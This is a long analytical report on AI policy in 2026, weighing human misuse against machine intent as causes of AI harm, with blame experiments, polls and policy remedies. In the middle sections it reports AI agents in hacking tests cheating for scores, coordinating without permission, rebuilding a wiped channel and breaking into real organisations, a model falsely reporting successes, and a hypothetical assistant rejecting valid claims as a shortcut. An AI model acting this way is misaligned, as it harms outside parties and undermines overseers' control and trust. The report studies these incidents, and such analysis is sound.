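Trump and Johnson lacked the political will to act, and Trump could veto any bill while Johnson controlled what reached the House floor. The House had only four more days in session before a six-week recess, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. These obstacles were already known on 8 September, so in this case Kingdon's model would have correctly predicted the outcome, not just explained it afterwards. In Herweg and colleagues' terms, an agenda window opened but a decision window did not.

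It is harder to judge whether the warnings brought a decision closer. They persuaded some Republicans, including Rogers, and gave old bills another chance of passing. But they also led the president, whom most Republicans follow, to call the danger a hoax, which could make it politically riskier for others in the party to take it seriously. YouGov's figures are consistent with that concern, though the split among voters may well have come first.

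Three months is also a short time for Congress. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, compares the mood in Congress with the mood after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and the COVID pandemic, when Congress passed major laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns with votes from both parties. The infrastructure law took ten months from the attack, and the other two about a year and a half.

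The new majority will control the agenda from January, which removes one obstacle. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Londono (2026), who prefers light regulation, writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that this gives Congress a reason to write a modest bill that Trump might sign.

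## Are AI harms better explained by human misuse or by machine intent?

The AI bills that stalled in Congress in 2026 assumed different causes of harm. A kill switch is useful against an AI system that keeps doing something its operators don't want, while the prison sentences in Sanders's bill can only deter people. Whether such remedies would work depends partly on whether AI harms come from human misuse or from an AI system's own goals or choices, called machine intent here.

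It can be hard to say which, as an invented example shows. An insurance company has 5,000 unprocessed claims, and a manager tells an AI assistant to clear the backlog by the end of the month. Approving a claim means checking documents and arranging a payment, while rejecting one takes a single letter. The assistant finishes on time by rejecting 2,000 claims, 800 of them valid. Three questions help to sort out the cause:

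- Who chose the end? The manager did, by asking for an empty queue.
- Who chose the means? The assistant did. Nobody told it to reject valid claims, and the manager would have said no if it had asked.
- Who could have prevented the harm? The manager could have asked for correct decisions and checked a sample of the rejections. The developer could have tested the assistant on tasks with a tempting shortcut. A regulator could have required a person to review each rejection.

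The manager was careless but did not misuse the assistant, because misuse means causing harm deliberately. If the manager had ordered the rejections to save money, that would have been misuse, though the customers would have received the same letters.

### People supply the aims

The main reason to look for a human cause is that people give AI systems their tasks. OpenAI had set its models a test of hacking ability before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack was not part of the test, but it began as an attempt to find the answers. *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the system had been given a goal and "followed that goal in the cleverest way it could think of".

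People also caused the deliberate harm on record. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes internet users who made cloned celebrity voices say hateful things, and developers who sell apps for making fake nude pictures of real people. These harms would not have happened without the users and developers, and we can explain them without supposing that the systems had goals of their own.

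Talk of machine intent can also excuse companies, because readers who learn only that a machine rebelled may never ask about the company's decisions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, disagreed with headlines that said OpenAI's agent had gone "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it", he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had deliberately loosened the models' safeguards to see what they could do, and Woodward thought it "slightly reckless" to let them get so far. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the company seemed to have isolated and monitored the test poorly. LaCasse reported that Senator Hawley called both the test and OpenAI's response to the attack "reckless".

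These are good reasons to hold people responsible, but responsibility is broader than misuse. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. If the company contained its models badly, it was negligent, and a law against malicious users would not have helped.

### What the records count

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses. Hoffmann studied over 200 of them closely and identified six ways AI leads to harm.

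| Mechanism | Who intends the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer, and usually the user | Online marketplaces allegedly rigged their search results against competitors |
| Misuse | The user | State-backed hackers used ChatGPT to help deceive their targets |
| Attack on an AI system | The attacker | Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards to obtain instructions for crimes |
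| AI failure | Nobody | Faulty facial recognition led to wrongful arrests |
| Failure of human oversight | Nobody | Reviewers accepted the results of a flawed voice check, and Britain cancelled thousands of visas |
| Integration harm | Nobody | Starbucks' scheduling software cut costs but gave staff unpredictable hours |

Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the six mechanisms fitted more recent cases. AI failures contributed to 89 of the incidents, more than any other mechanism. Another 48 were either harm by design or misuse, but Hoffmann couldn't tell which, because outsiders seldom know what model a wrongdoer used. Most incidents in the sample involved no intention to harm, which suggests that the typical recorded AI harm is neither a crime nor the result of machine intent.

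Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should get, based on a questionnaire. Many people lost hours although their health had not changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the software's supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look. Neither machine intent nor human misuse explains the harm, since the software only applied its formula and nobody was trying to deprive people of care.

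Even the label "human" can mislead. Hoffmann counts many crashes of partly automated cars as failures of oversight, because the driver should have been watching the road. But American investigators found many cases where the car handed back control less than one second before impact. Few drivers could have done anything in that time, so the carmaker's design was at least partly to blame.

In the CSET figures, Hoffmann treated doubtful cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, which probably makes deliberate harm look rarer than it is. But the database relies on journalists, who prefer striking stories, and this probably makes misuse look more common. It is hard to say which bias is larger. None of the six mechanisms covers machine intent. The intentional ones all attribute the intention to a person, so an agent that chose to break into a website would probably count as an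 AI failure. The sample also predates the agent attacks of 2026. The figures therefore show only that people had found other explanations for the harms on record by 2025, not that machine intent never causes harm.

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and frameworks and sorts them by cause and intent. MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a risk as having an AI cause if it results from a decision or action by an AI system, and as intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The rejected insurance claims would therefore have an AI cause. Whether they were intentional depends on whose goal one considers, because the manager did not expect the rejections, but they were a predictable result of the assistant's shortcut.

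The repository's first edition listed 777 risks in 2024, of which 51 per cent had an AI cause and 34 per cent a human cause. Thirty-five per cent were intentional, 37 per cent were unintentional, and the rest were unclear or fell into neither group. The current edition is more than twice as large, so its shares may differ.

The repository counts risks that experts have described in documents, not events, so such figures are not evidence that AI systems cause more harm than people do. An AI takeover mentioned in ten documents can have ten entries without ever having happened, while a common harm that no document lists has none. MIT also runs a tracker of actual events, which uses language models to classify events from the same news-based database that Hoffmann used (MIT AI Risk Repository, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026).

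### Spies who left most of the work to AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps in each attack, and Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

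This hacking campaign was clearly misuse, because it would not have happened without the spies. But their decisions explain less of what happened than a hacker's would in an ordinary case, because the model worked out much of how to reach the goal they chose. The model also sometimes reported successes that had not happened, so the spies had to check its results.

The spies could have prevented the harm by choosing not to attack, but regulators can't rely on that. Anthropic closed the spies' accounts after detecting them, and might have limited the damage by doing so earlier. The targets could also have had better defences. A rule against misuse would address the spies' choice, but closing accounts earlier and improving defences would work just as well against an AI system that nobody had told to attack.

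The spies had got the model to cooperate by pretending that the work was legitimate security testing. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its own staff had mistakenly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In both cases, the model broke into real organisations after people had misled it about what it was doing, though only the spies meant to deceive it.

### Harm that nobody ordered

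The agent attacks of 2026 are the hardest cases for the misuse view, because there was no bad actor to remove. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company concluded that agents without proper safeguards can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Its investigators found four patterns that contributed to the attack:

- Agents cheated to get a better score.
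- They persisted with tasks that seemed impossible.
- They communicated with each other without permission.
- They adopted goals from one another.

The test encouraged some of this. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93 per cent were among those 198. OpenAI had set goals that its agents may have had no honest way to reach.

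But a badly chosen goal doesn't explain everything the agents did. In early July, OpenAI's security team wiped an improvised message board that the agents had been using, without realising what it was. Within days the agents had built another. This is the best argument for speaking of machine intent, because we would expect agents to look for another route when one closes if we think of them as trying to pass a test, but not if we think of them as broken.

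Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Nolan that models often break their users' rules when that is the easiest way to finish a task, and that recent models cheat and lie much more than earlier ones.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes a position between Bengio's and Woodward's. He told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, provided it didn't imply that the model had developed malicious goals. He also rejected the idea that the model had just done what OpenAI told it to, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the test.

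Ó hÉigeartaigh's July comment that the models had kept to their goal looks a little too simple in light of the account OpenAI published in August. Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and information for the group, which they called a "swarm". One doubted whether it had permission to attack an outside company, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Others refused to take part. All this grew out of a test that people had set, but the agents themselves chose the means and, in some cases, intermediate goals.

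Anthropic changed its view of three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and Claude, which had been instructed to break into a fictional target, treated real systems as part of the exercise. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) likewise attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by the configuration error.

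On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and revised its diagnosis. It now found two kinds of misalignment. Claude had reasoned with bias, explaining away evidence that its targets were real, and had acted recklessly to complete its task.

Much of the evidence came from experiments on the most serious case. Researchers restarted the model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the incident and changed the information it saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that everything was simulated therefore can't fully explain its actions. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

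The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. These differences mean that "the machine's intent" can't be a single thing that all the models share.

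Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or had tried to hide evidence. It also believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Poor isolation does not explain a separate British case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions.

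People could probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack too. In late May, OpenAI staff had seen an agent using the internet without permission, but the people who handled the July security problem did not grasp how serious this was. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the instructions and software around its public chatbot cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made with hindsight, but it has little reason to exaggerate how easily it could have avoided an embarrassing attack.

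Knowing who could have prevented a harm doesn't explain why it happened. OpenAI had tested its barriers and thought they would hold, but the agents found a way through them. To build better barriers, engineers have to predict what an agent will try, which they can do best by asking what would help it succeed at its task. So even someone who holds OpenAI entirely responsible needs some idea of the agents' goals to explain what went wrong. Hawley's description of the company as reckless is compatible with Anthropic's description of its model as reckless.

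Misuse therefore better explains the spying campaign, and machine intent better explains how the agents behaved in 2026, if "intent" refers to their choice of means and not to a grand aim of their own. Neither explains a case like the one in Arkansas.

### Rejecting the choice

Several writers reject the choice between misuse and machine intent. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that discussions of misuse and accidents overlook structural risk. AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence, for instance, even if nobody misused it and it did not malfunction. They wanted analysts to ask how a technology changes the setting in which people act, for example whether it makes attack harder to distinguish from defence or forces companies to trade safety against performance.

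The 2026 incidents give this view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's kind of testing was "totally normal". One careless manager is a poor explanation for failures at two rival companies. Competition might have led both to take too little care, or they may just have been slow to notice that tests designed for weaker models had become dangerous. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know whether staff asked for stricter isolation and were refused for lack of time or money.

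In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), AI researcher David Krueger objects to both words. He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, which excuses developers, while "misuse" suggests that someone malicious intended it. He thinks most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal gain.

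Rohin Shah, later lead author on Google DeepMind's paper on AI safety, replied that people can still assign blame for something they call an "accident". People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that people would then conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would ignore the pressures that make them careless.

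Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, defended a simpler distinction between an AI system doing what its designers intended and doing something they never wanted. In Byrnes's experience, newcomers need this distinction because they tend to assume that any AI catastrophe must be caused by someone who wanted one. Krueger answered that intentions are incomplete. If two countries' military AI systems wiped out humanity while fighting each other, it would be odd to say the designers had intended it, even though each system might have been doing what its own side asked.

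Krueger is right that a choice between accident and misuse leaves out negligence, the category that fits the insurance manager and perhaps OpenAI. Hoffmann similarly acknowledges that intention in the CSET categories is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness between the innocent and malicious cases. Shah's objection is also fair, because a word like "structural" can obscure a company's negligence as easily as "accident" can.

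In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2025), the AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further and suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. While AI systems were tools, it was fairly clear when a person was using one to do harm. As they become agents, Ngo expects misuse to consist mainly of telling an AI system to carry out a task by itself. After that instruction, an attack that a criminal ordered will look much like one that nobody ordered.

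Hugging Face, for example, reported the break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). It had to lock out the intruder and repair its systems whether the agents came from a spy or a test.

Ngo gives two reasons for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. First, much of the technical work overlaps, since monitoring an AI system for misalignment takes much the same tools as monitoring its users for misuse. Second, each category contains threats that call for opposite policies. If terrorists are the people most likely to make biological weapons, governments have a reason to restrict freely available AI models. If hostile states are more likely to make them, those states will have powerful AI anyway, and freely available models might help everyone else defend themselves.

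Ngo would instead have people watch for "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to take power illegitimately. It would often not matter who was in charge of such a group. This seems right for defenders stopping an attack in progress, but less so afterwards, when people and models need different remedies. The threat of prison may deter a spy but not a model, which retraining may change instead. The Hugging Face agents also fit the definition poorly, because they took control of computers mainly to pass a test.

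Google DeepMind's researchers kept the distinction in their 2025 paper and added two further classes. All four can be versions of the insurance example.

| Class | What would have happened at the insurance company |
|---|---|
| Misuse | The manager orders the assistant to reject valid claims, against the developer's wishes |
| Misalignment | The assistant rejects claims that it knows are valid, because this clears the queue faster |
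| Mistakes | The assistant misreads some forms and rejects valid claims without knowing that they are valid |
| Structural risks | Every insurer cuts its checks to keep up with faster rivals, and valid claims fail across the industry with no single firm at fault |

The four classes are useful because each suggests a different place to look for a remedy. They also avoid blaming the machine for every harm that no person intended. But they have no obvious place for the careless manager in the original example, who helped cause a harm that would count as misalignment in the table.

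The line between misalignment and mistakes is the hardest to draw, because it depends on what the AI system knew. In Anthropic's July account, its incidents were mostly mistakes, because Claude believed its targets were simulated. In the September account, the same break-ins were closer to misalignment, because the company had changed its view of what Claude knew. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its answer even though it had the full transcripts and could rerun its own models, whereas a customer with a rejected claim would have only the letter to judge from.

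## Whom do people blame for AI harms, and which rules follow from the blame?

Voters and jurors usually hear about an AI harm second-hand and have to judge from a short account who was at fault. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how British and American participants make this judgment. The studies all used the same invented crime but varied who made which decisions.

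### One bank hack, told several ways

In the first study, 50 people read that a man named Henry Brown had asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning crime. The system weighed its options and hacked hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lost millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could give both high scores.

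Participants rated the AI 80 as a cause of the losses and Brown 42. They also blamed the AI more, 78 against 45, and thought it had been better able to foresee the outcome. In their written explanations, they mentioned intent or foresight most often, followed by the AI's autonomy and the fact that it had broken a rule.

The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

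| Version of the story | User as cause | AI as cause | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI sets its own goal and chooses to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

When Brown ordered the crime, participants held him more responsible than the AI that committed it. In earlier research on pairs of people, participants usually saw the person who carried out an order as a greater cause than the person who gave it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as a tool with little freedom to refuse. Real systems have more freedom to refuse, since chatbots often turn down criminal requests and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

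In the last version, Brown only tells the AI about his political ambitions and his need for campaign money. The AI infers that wealth would increase its own influence, and it robs the bank for itself. This is a small version of the power-seeking that MIRI warns about, yet participants judged it almost exactly like a criminal shortcut. With just over 50 people reading each version, the study could have missed a real difference of about ten points, but the differences it found were three points or less. An advocate who wants people to hold AI systems responsible may not need a story about a machine that craves power. (Brown, who had only talked about his plans, still scored 48 as a cause.)

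For the third study, Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people and swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. Together, the second and third studies give a score for a human and an AI in each role.

| Role | Human as cause | AI as cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an explicit order to hack the bank | 82 | 56 |
| Carries out that order | 84 | 62 |
| Asks only for money | 51 | 27 |
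| Chooses to hack the bank after a vague request | 93 | 80 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every role, by 13 to 26 points. They mostly blamed an AI that chose to rob a bank, but they would have blamed a person even more for the same choice.

The comparison isn't randomised, because the two studies recruited people separately, and participants in the third study were about seven years older on average. The swapped story is also harder to take seriously, since the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign. The pattern may not hold for other harms. In the earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review, people blamed driverless cars more than the humans involved, but blamed a farming robot less than a person or a company that made the same decision. In health care, they judged humans and AI about equally.

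### Adding the company

The first three studies left out the company that built the AI, so participants may have blamed the machine because there was no one else to blame. In the fourth study, with another 160 people, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that was at fault.

In one version, Brown orders the hack. The developer knows from its own tests that the system can suggest ways to attack banks, but releases it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Brown scored 86 as a cause, the developer 78 and the AI 54. In the other version, Brown asks only for money and goes grocery shopping while the AI works, and the developer has not tested the system properly. In that version, the developer scored 82 as a cause, the AI 73 and Brown 38. Their scores for blame fell in the same order, at 82, 68 and 36.

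If participants in the earlier studies had been using "the AI" as shorthand for its maker, the AI's responsibility score should have dropped sharply once the maker was included. It fell from 80 to 73, which could be due to chance. The score for Brown, the user, fell from 51 to 38, even though this time he had left the AI unsupervised. Adding the company therefore seems to have reduced the responsibility assigned to the user more than that assigned to the AI.

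The second version is the closest of these stories to the Hugging Face attack, in which agents chose the means and their developer had contained them badly. It suggests that people can call an agent "rogue" and still hold its developer responsible. Carro and Lagnado see this as evidence against a "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody will answer for what an autonomous system does. This evidence is only partly convincing, because the developer had done something wrong in both versions. No participant read about a developer that had tested its system carefully and still failed to prevent the hack. Lawmakers need to know how people would judge that case when deciding whether developers should pay for all damage their systems cause or only for damage due to carelessness.

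Participants blamed the developer about as much for failing to run proper tests (82) as for ignoring a worrying result (78), though they thought the harm was much easier for it to foresee when it had the result (81 versus 62). On these figures, a company would gain nothing in public opinion by avoiding tests so it could plead ignorance. However, the scenario in which the developer ignored its test result also included a criminal user, who may have drawn some of the blame.

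The fifth study, also with 160 people, split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown ordered the crime, his causal score was 89, the tool's 57 and the model's 52. When he asked only for money, the tool scored 78, the model 69 and Brown 25, about half his score in the second study. Carro and Lagnado report that splitting the AI also lowered its causal score, from 80 to 69. But 69 is the score of the language model alone, and the average for the two parts is about 74. The main effect was again to lower Brown's score.

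All five studies use the same fictional bank hack. Participants read in the basic story that the AI "took the initiative" and acted "autonomously", so they had little to work out about points that people dispute after a real incident.

Even so, blame seems to depend more on the details of a case than on general alarm about AI. Small changes to the story moved Brown's score by 30 points or more, while the "Doomsday" packet that Hou and colleagues tested did not seem to change how people ranked users and developers by responsibility.

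### Do people fear criminals or agents more?

In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents, while 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm and 12 per cent gave no opinion. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the sample as 1,202 adults and the margin of error as 3.5 percentage points, so the gap is much too large to be a sampling accident. More people chose humans even though interviewing began about two weeks after Coxon's warning, while attacks by AI agents were in the news.

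This is consistent with the bank experiments, because someone can expect most harm to come from criminals and still blame an AI system that robs a bank unasked. The poll also made respondents choose between two answers that often overlap in real cases. The Chinese spying campaign, in which people picked the targets and Claude did most of the work, would fit either answer. Harm caused by a careless company would fit neither very well, though some 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot.

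People agreed much more about what to do:

- 91 per cent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74 per cent who thought it very important.
- 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it.
- 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.
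- 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14 per cent did the opposite, as reported in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

So many people supported independent standards that they must have included most of those who feared human misuse and most of those who feared agents. Even if the 9 per cent who opposed the standards all feared agents, nearly three quarters of the people who feared agents would not have opposed them. But 69 per cent also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how people would weigh that against safety.

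Answers to Quinnipiac's broadest question changed little after the September warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September 53 per cent did, and 34 per cent expected more good than harm both times. The share expecting more harm had risen more before March, from 44 per cent in April 2025. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 65 to 72 per cent between March and September. Quinnipiac's March results included no question comparing human misuse with autonomous agents, so these polls cannot show whether the summer's attacks made people more afraid of agents.

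Demand for rules was also high before the warnings. In March, 74 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In June, voters polled for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative, and wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down. The institute campaigns for such rules, which is a reason for caution about its choice of questions. But *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar result from the polling centre AP-NORC. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many said the same of protecting American workers.

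### Four kinds of causal story

Deborah Stone's 1989 paper *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* helps to explain why it matters politically whom people blame. Her theory sorts causes by whether somebody acted on purpose and whether they intended the result.

| Cause | What happened | Example | Blame and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody guided the event or intended the result | A flood | Nobody is to blame, so government helps the victims and prepares for the next one |
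| Mechanical | A machine, or a person acting like one, carried out someone else's will | Software rejects valid insurance claims because its owner set it up to do so | Blame passes to whoever designed or controls the mechanism, who must change it |
| Intentional | Somebody acted on purpose and knew what harm would follow | A company pollutes a river to save money | The culprit is to blame, so government punishes or bans the conduct |
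| Inadvertent | Somebody acted on purpose but did not intend the harm | A manager demands an empty queue, and an assistant rejects valid claims | The culprit was careless or ignorant, so government sets standards of care and makes them pay |

The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* uses similar examples, with floods in the accidental category and polluting companies in the intentional one. Stone's main point is that people in politics compete to move a problem from one category to another. Those who want action try to show that somebody caused a supposed accident, while the accused try to show that the harm was accidental. If that fails, they may admit to a mistake that nobody could have foreseen.

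The arguments over the 2026 incidents followed this pattern. In its first account, Anthropic emphasized a configuration error, which is close to an accident. Senator Hawley called OpenAI "reckless", which comes close to alleging intent without claiming that the company wanted the attack.

An explanation of what causes AI harms also gives authority to whoever claims to be able to fix the problem. Police and intelligence agencies have a claim to deal with it if the cause is misuse, but researchers who test AI systems have a stronger claim if the cause is how the systems behave on their own.

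AI agents fit this theory awkwardly, because only people have purposes in Stone's scheme. Stone listed machines that run out of control among the accidents, along with earthquakes. But many participants in the bank experiments treated the AI as if it had acted on purpose, which would make the hack an intentional harm with a culprit that nobody can sue or imprison. Any resulting rule must therefore place duties on people, usually the developer. The story of a rogue agent can be used both by companies to excuse themselves and by campaigners to demand regulation. The companies' excuse gets weaker with each incident they disclose, because the next one is easier to foresee.

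### From causes to rules

Applied to AI, the theory suggests a different set of rules for each cause in the debate.

| Cause | Who gets the blame | Remedies it suggests | A law or bill of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | Limits on access to dangerous abilities, and criminal penalties | The Take It Down Act (2025), which makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes |
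| Machine intent | The AI system, and whoever released it | Safety tests, a means of shutting systems down, and pauses | Lieu and Moran's "kill switch" bill, still in Congress |
| Developer negligence | The company | Liability for damage, and outside audits | California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, which required reasonable care and outside auditors |
| Structural causes | No single person or company | Agreements between rivals or governments, and competition rules | Sanders and Casar's proposed pause, which would hold back competing American developers together; the EU's Digital Markets Act (2022), which restricts the largest online platforms |

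The table shows which remedy would make sense if a given cause were the right one, but it doesn't show that people who blame a particular culprit support the matching law. Carro and Lagnado asked no questions about policy, and Quinnipiac's published summary doesn't compare the policy views of people who feared misuse with those of people who feared agents. A better test would give each person one of several versions of the same hack, with a different party at fault in each, and then ask whether they favour longer prison sentences, shutdown requirements, liability for developers or a pause.

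The structural row is the least settled because it contains two diagnoses with opposite remedies. If companies cut corners because they are racing each other, government could help them agree to slow down. If the problem is that a few companies have too much power, government should encourage more competitors, which could speed up the race. The Digital Markets Act addresses the second diagnosis but not the first. Stone also thought complex causes were of little use in politics because they leave nobody in particular to take responsibility. That may be why politicians talk more readily about criminals and rogue agents than about incentives.

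Some bills belong in more than one row. Sanders and Casar's pause responds to both machine intent and a race, although its penalties fall on people. Lieu and Moran's kill switch could also help against misuse, since a company could use it to stop a system that criminals were exploiting. It would do little about a copy that criminals had downloaded and stripped of the switch.

Other measures work whether the harm comes from people misusing AI or from AI systems acting on their own. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the Trump administration recommended in 2025, could catch a dangerous order from a terrorist or an AI agent. Strong security around a developer's most capable models makes it harder for spies to steal them and for the models to copy themselves elsewhere. The voluntary White House accord covers both weapons risks, which mostly concern misuse, and hacking by the models themselves.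 Independent standards of the kind that 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported could address the same risks with legally binding rules.

SB 53's requirement to report serious incidents also covers more than one kind of cause. Without such reports, people outside a company may be unable to tell whether a user, an AI system or the company's carelessness was responsible, and a legislature could easily write a rule that addresses the wrong cause.

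## How can uncertain AI futures be communicated without misleading?

Most of the argument about AI is over harms and benefits that haven't happened yet. Anyone who describes them has to decide how much detail to give, how frightening or hopeful to sound, and how to express uncertainty. Researchers have tested all of these choices, though mostly on topics other than AI.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

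The chance of two events both happening is never higher than the chance of either one. For example, the chance of rain and wind tomorrow is at most the chance of rain. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this conjunction rule perhaps the simplest law of probability, and showed that people often break it. In their best-known example, most people thought Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They judged how likely each description was by how well it fit her, and the added detail made it fit better.

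Experts made a similar mistake about world politics. Everyday Statistics' *The Conjunction Fallacy* describes how the two psychologists asked policy experts about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some experts estimated the chance of a break for any reason. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break would follow. The second group gave the higher average estimate, although an invasion was only one of the ways a break could happen.

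Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took this experiment as a warning about futurists. He pointed out in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that adding detail to a prediction can make it seem more plausible but less probable.

But the experts who read about Poland may have been closer to the truth. Each expert saw only one version, so nobody gave two contradictory answers. Those who had to think of reasons for a break themselves may have overlooked an invasion and set their estimate too low. A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* can therefore alert readers to possibilities they would have missed, though it can also make one future seem too likely.

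### One route or several

Suppose a story about AI has five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. Every step is more likely than not, but the chance of the whole story is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. At 90 per cent a step it would be about 59 per cent, and at 50 per cent a step about 3 per cent. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore lead people to disagree widely about how likely the whole story is.

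The ending itself may be more likely than 17 per cent, because other stories could also lead to it. If three independent routes each have a 17 per cent chance, the chance that all three fail is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83, or about 57 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 43 per cent.

Real routes are seldom independent. Most stories of an AI takeover assume that developers can't control very capable systems, and most stories of AI abundance assume that such systems arrive soon. The more steps the routes have in common, the less each extra route adds:

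| Steps that the three routes share | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| The first | 39% |
| The first three | 30% |
| The first four | 23% |

A critic who finds an implausible step in a scenario has shown only that that route to the outcome is unlikely. But an advocate who replies that there are many other routes should say which steps those routes share. The number of steps in a scenario is also partly a matter of choice. Someone who splits it into ten steps and gives each a 70 per cent chance will get about 3 per cent overall, which may only mean that they underestimated how likely the later steps become once the earlier ones have happened.

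### Fear, and something to do about it

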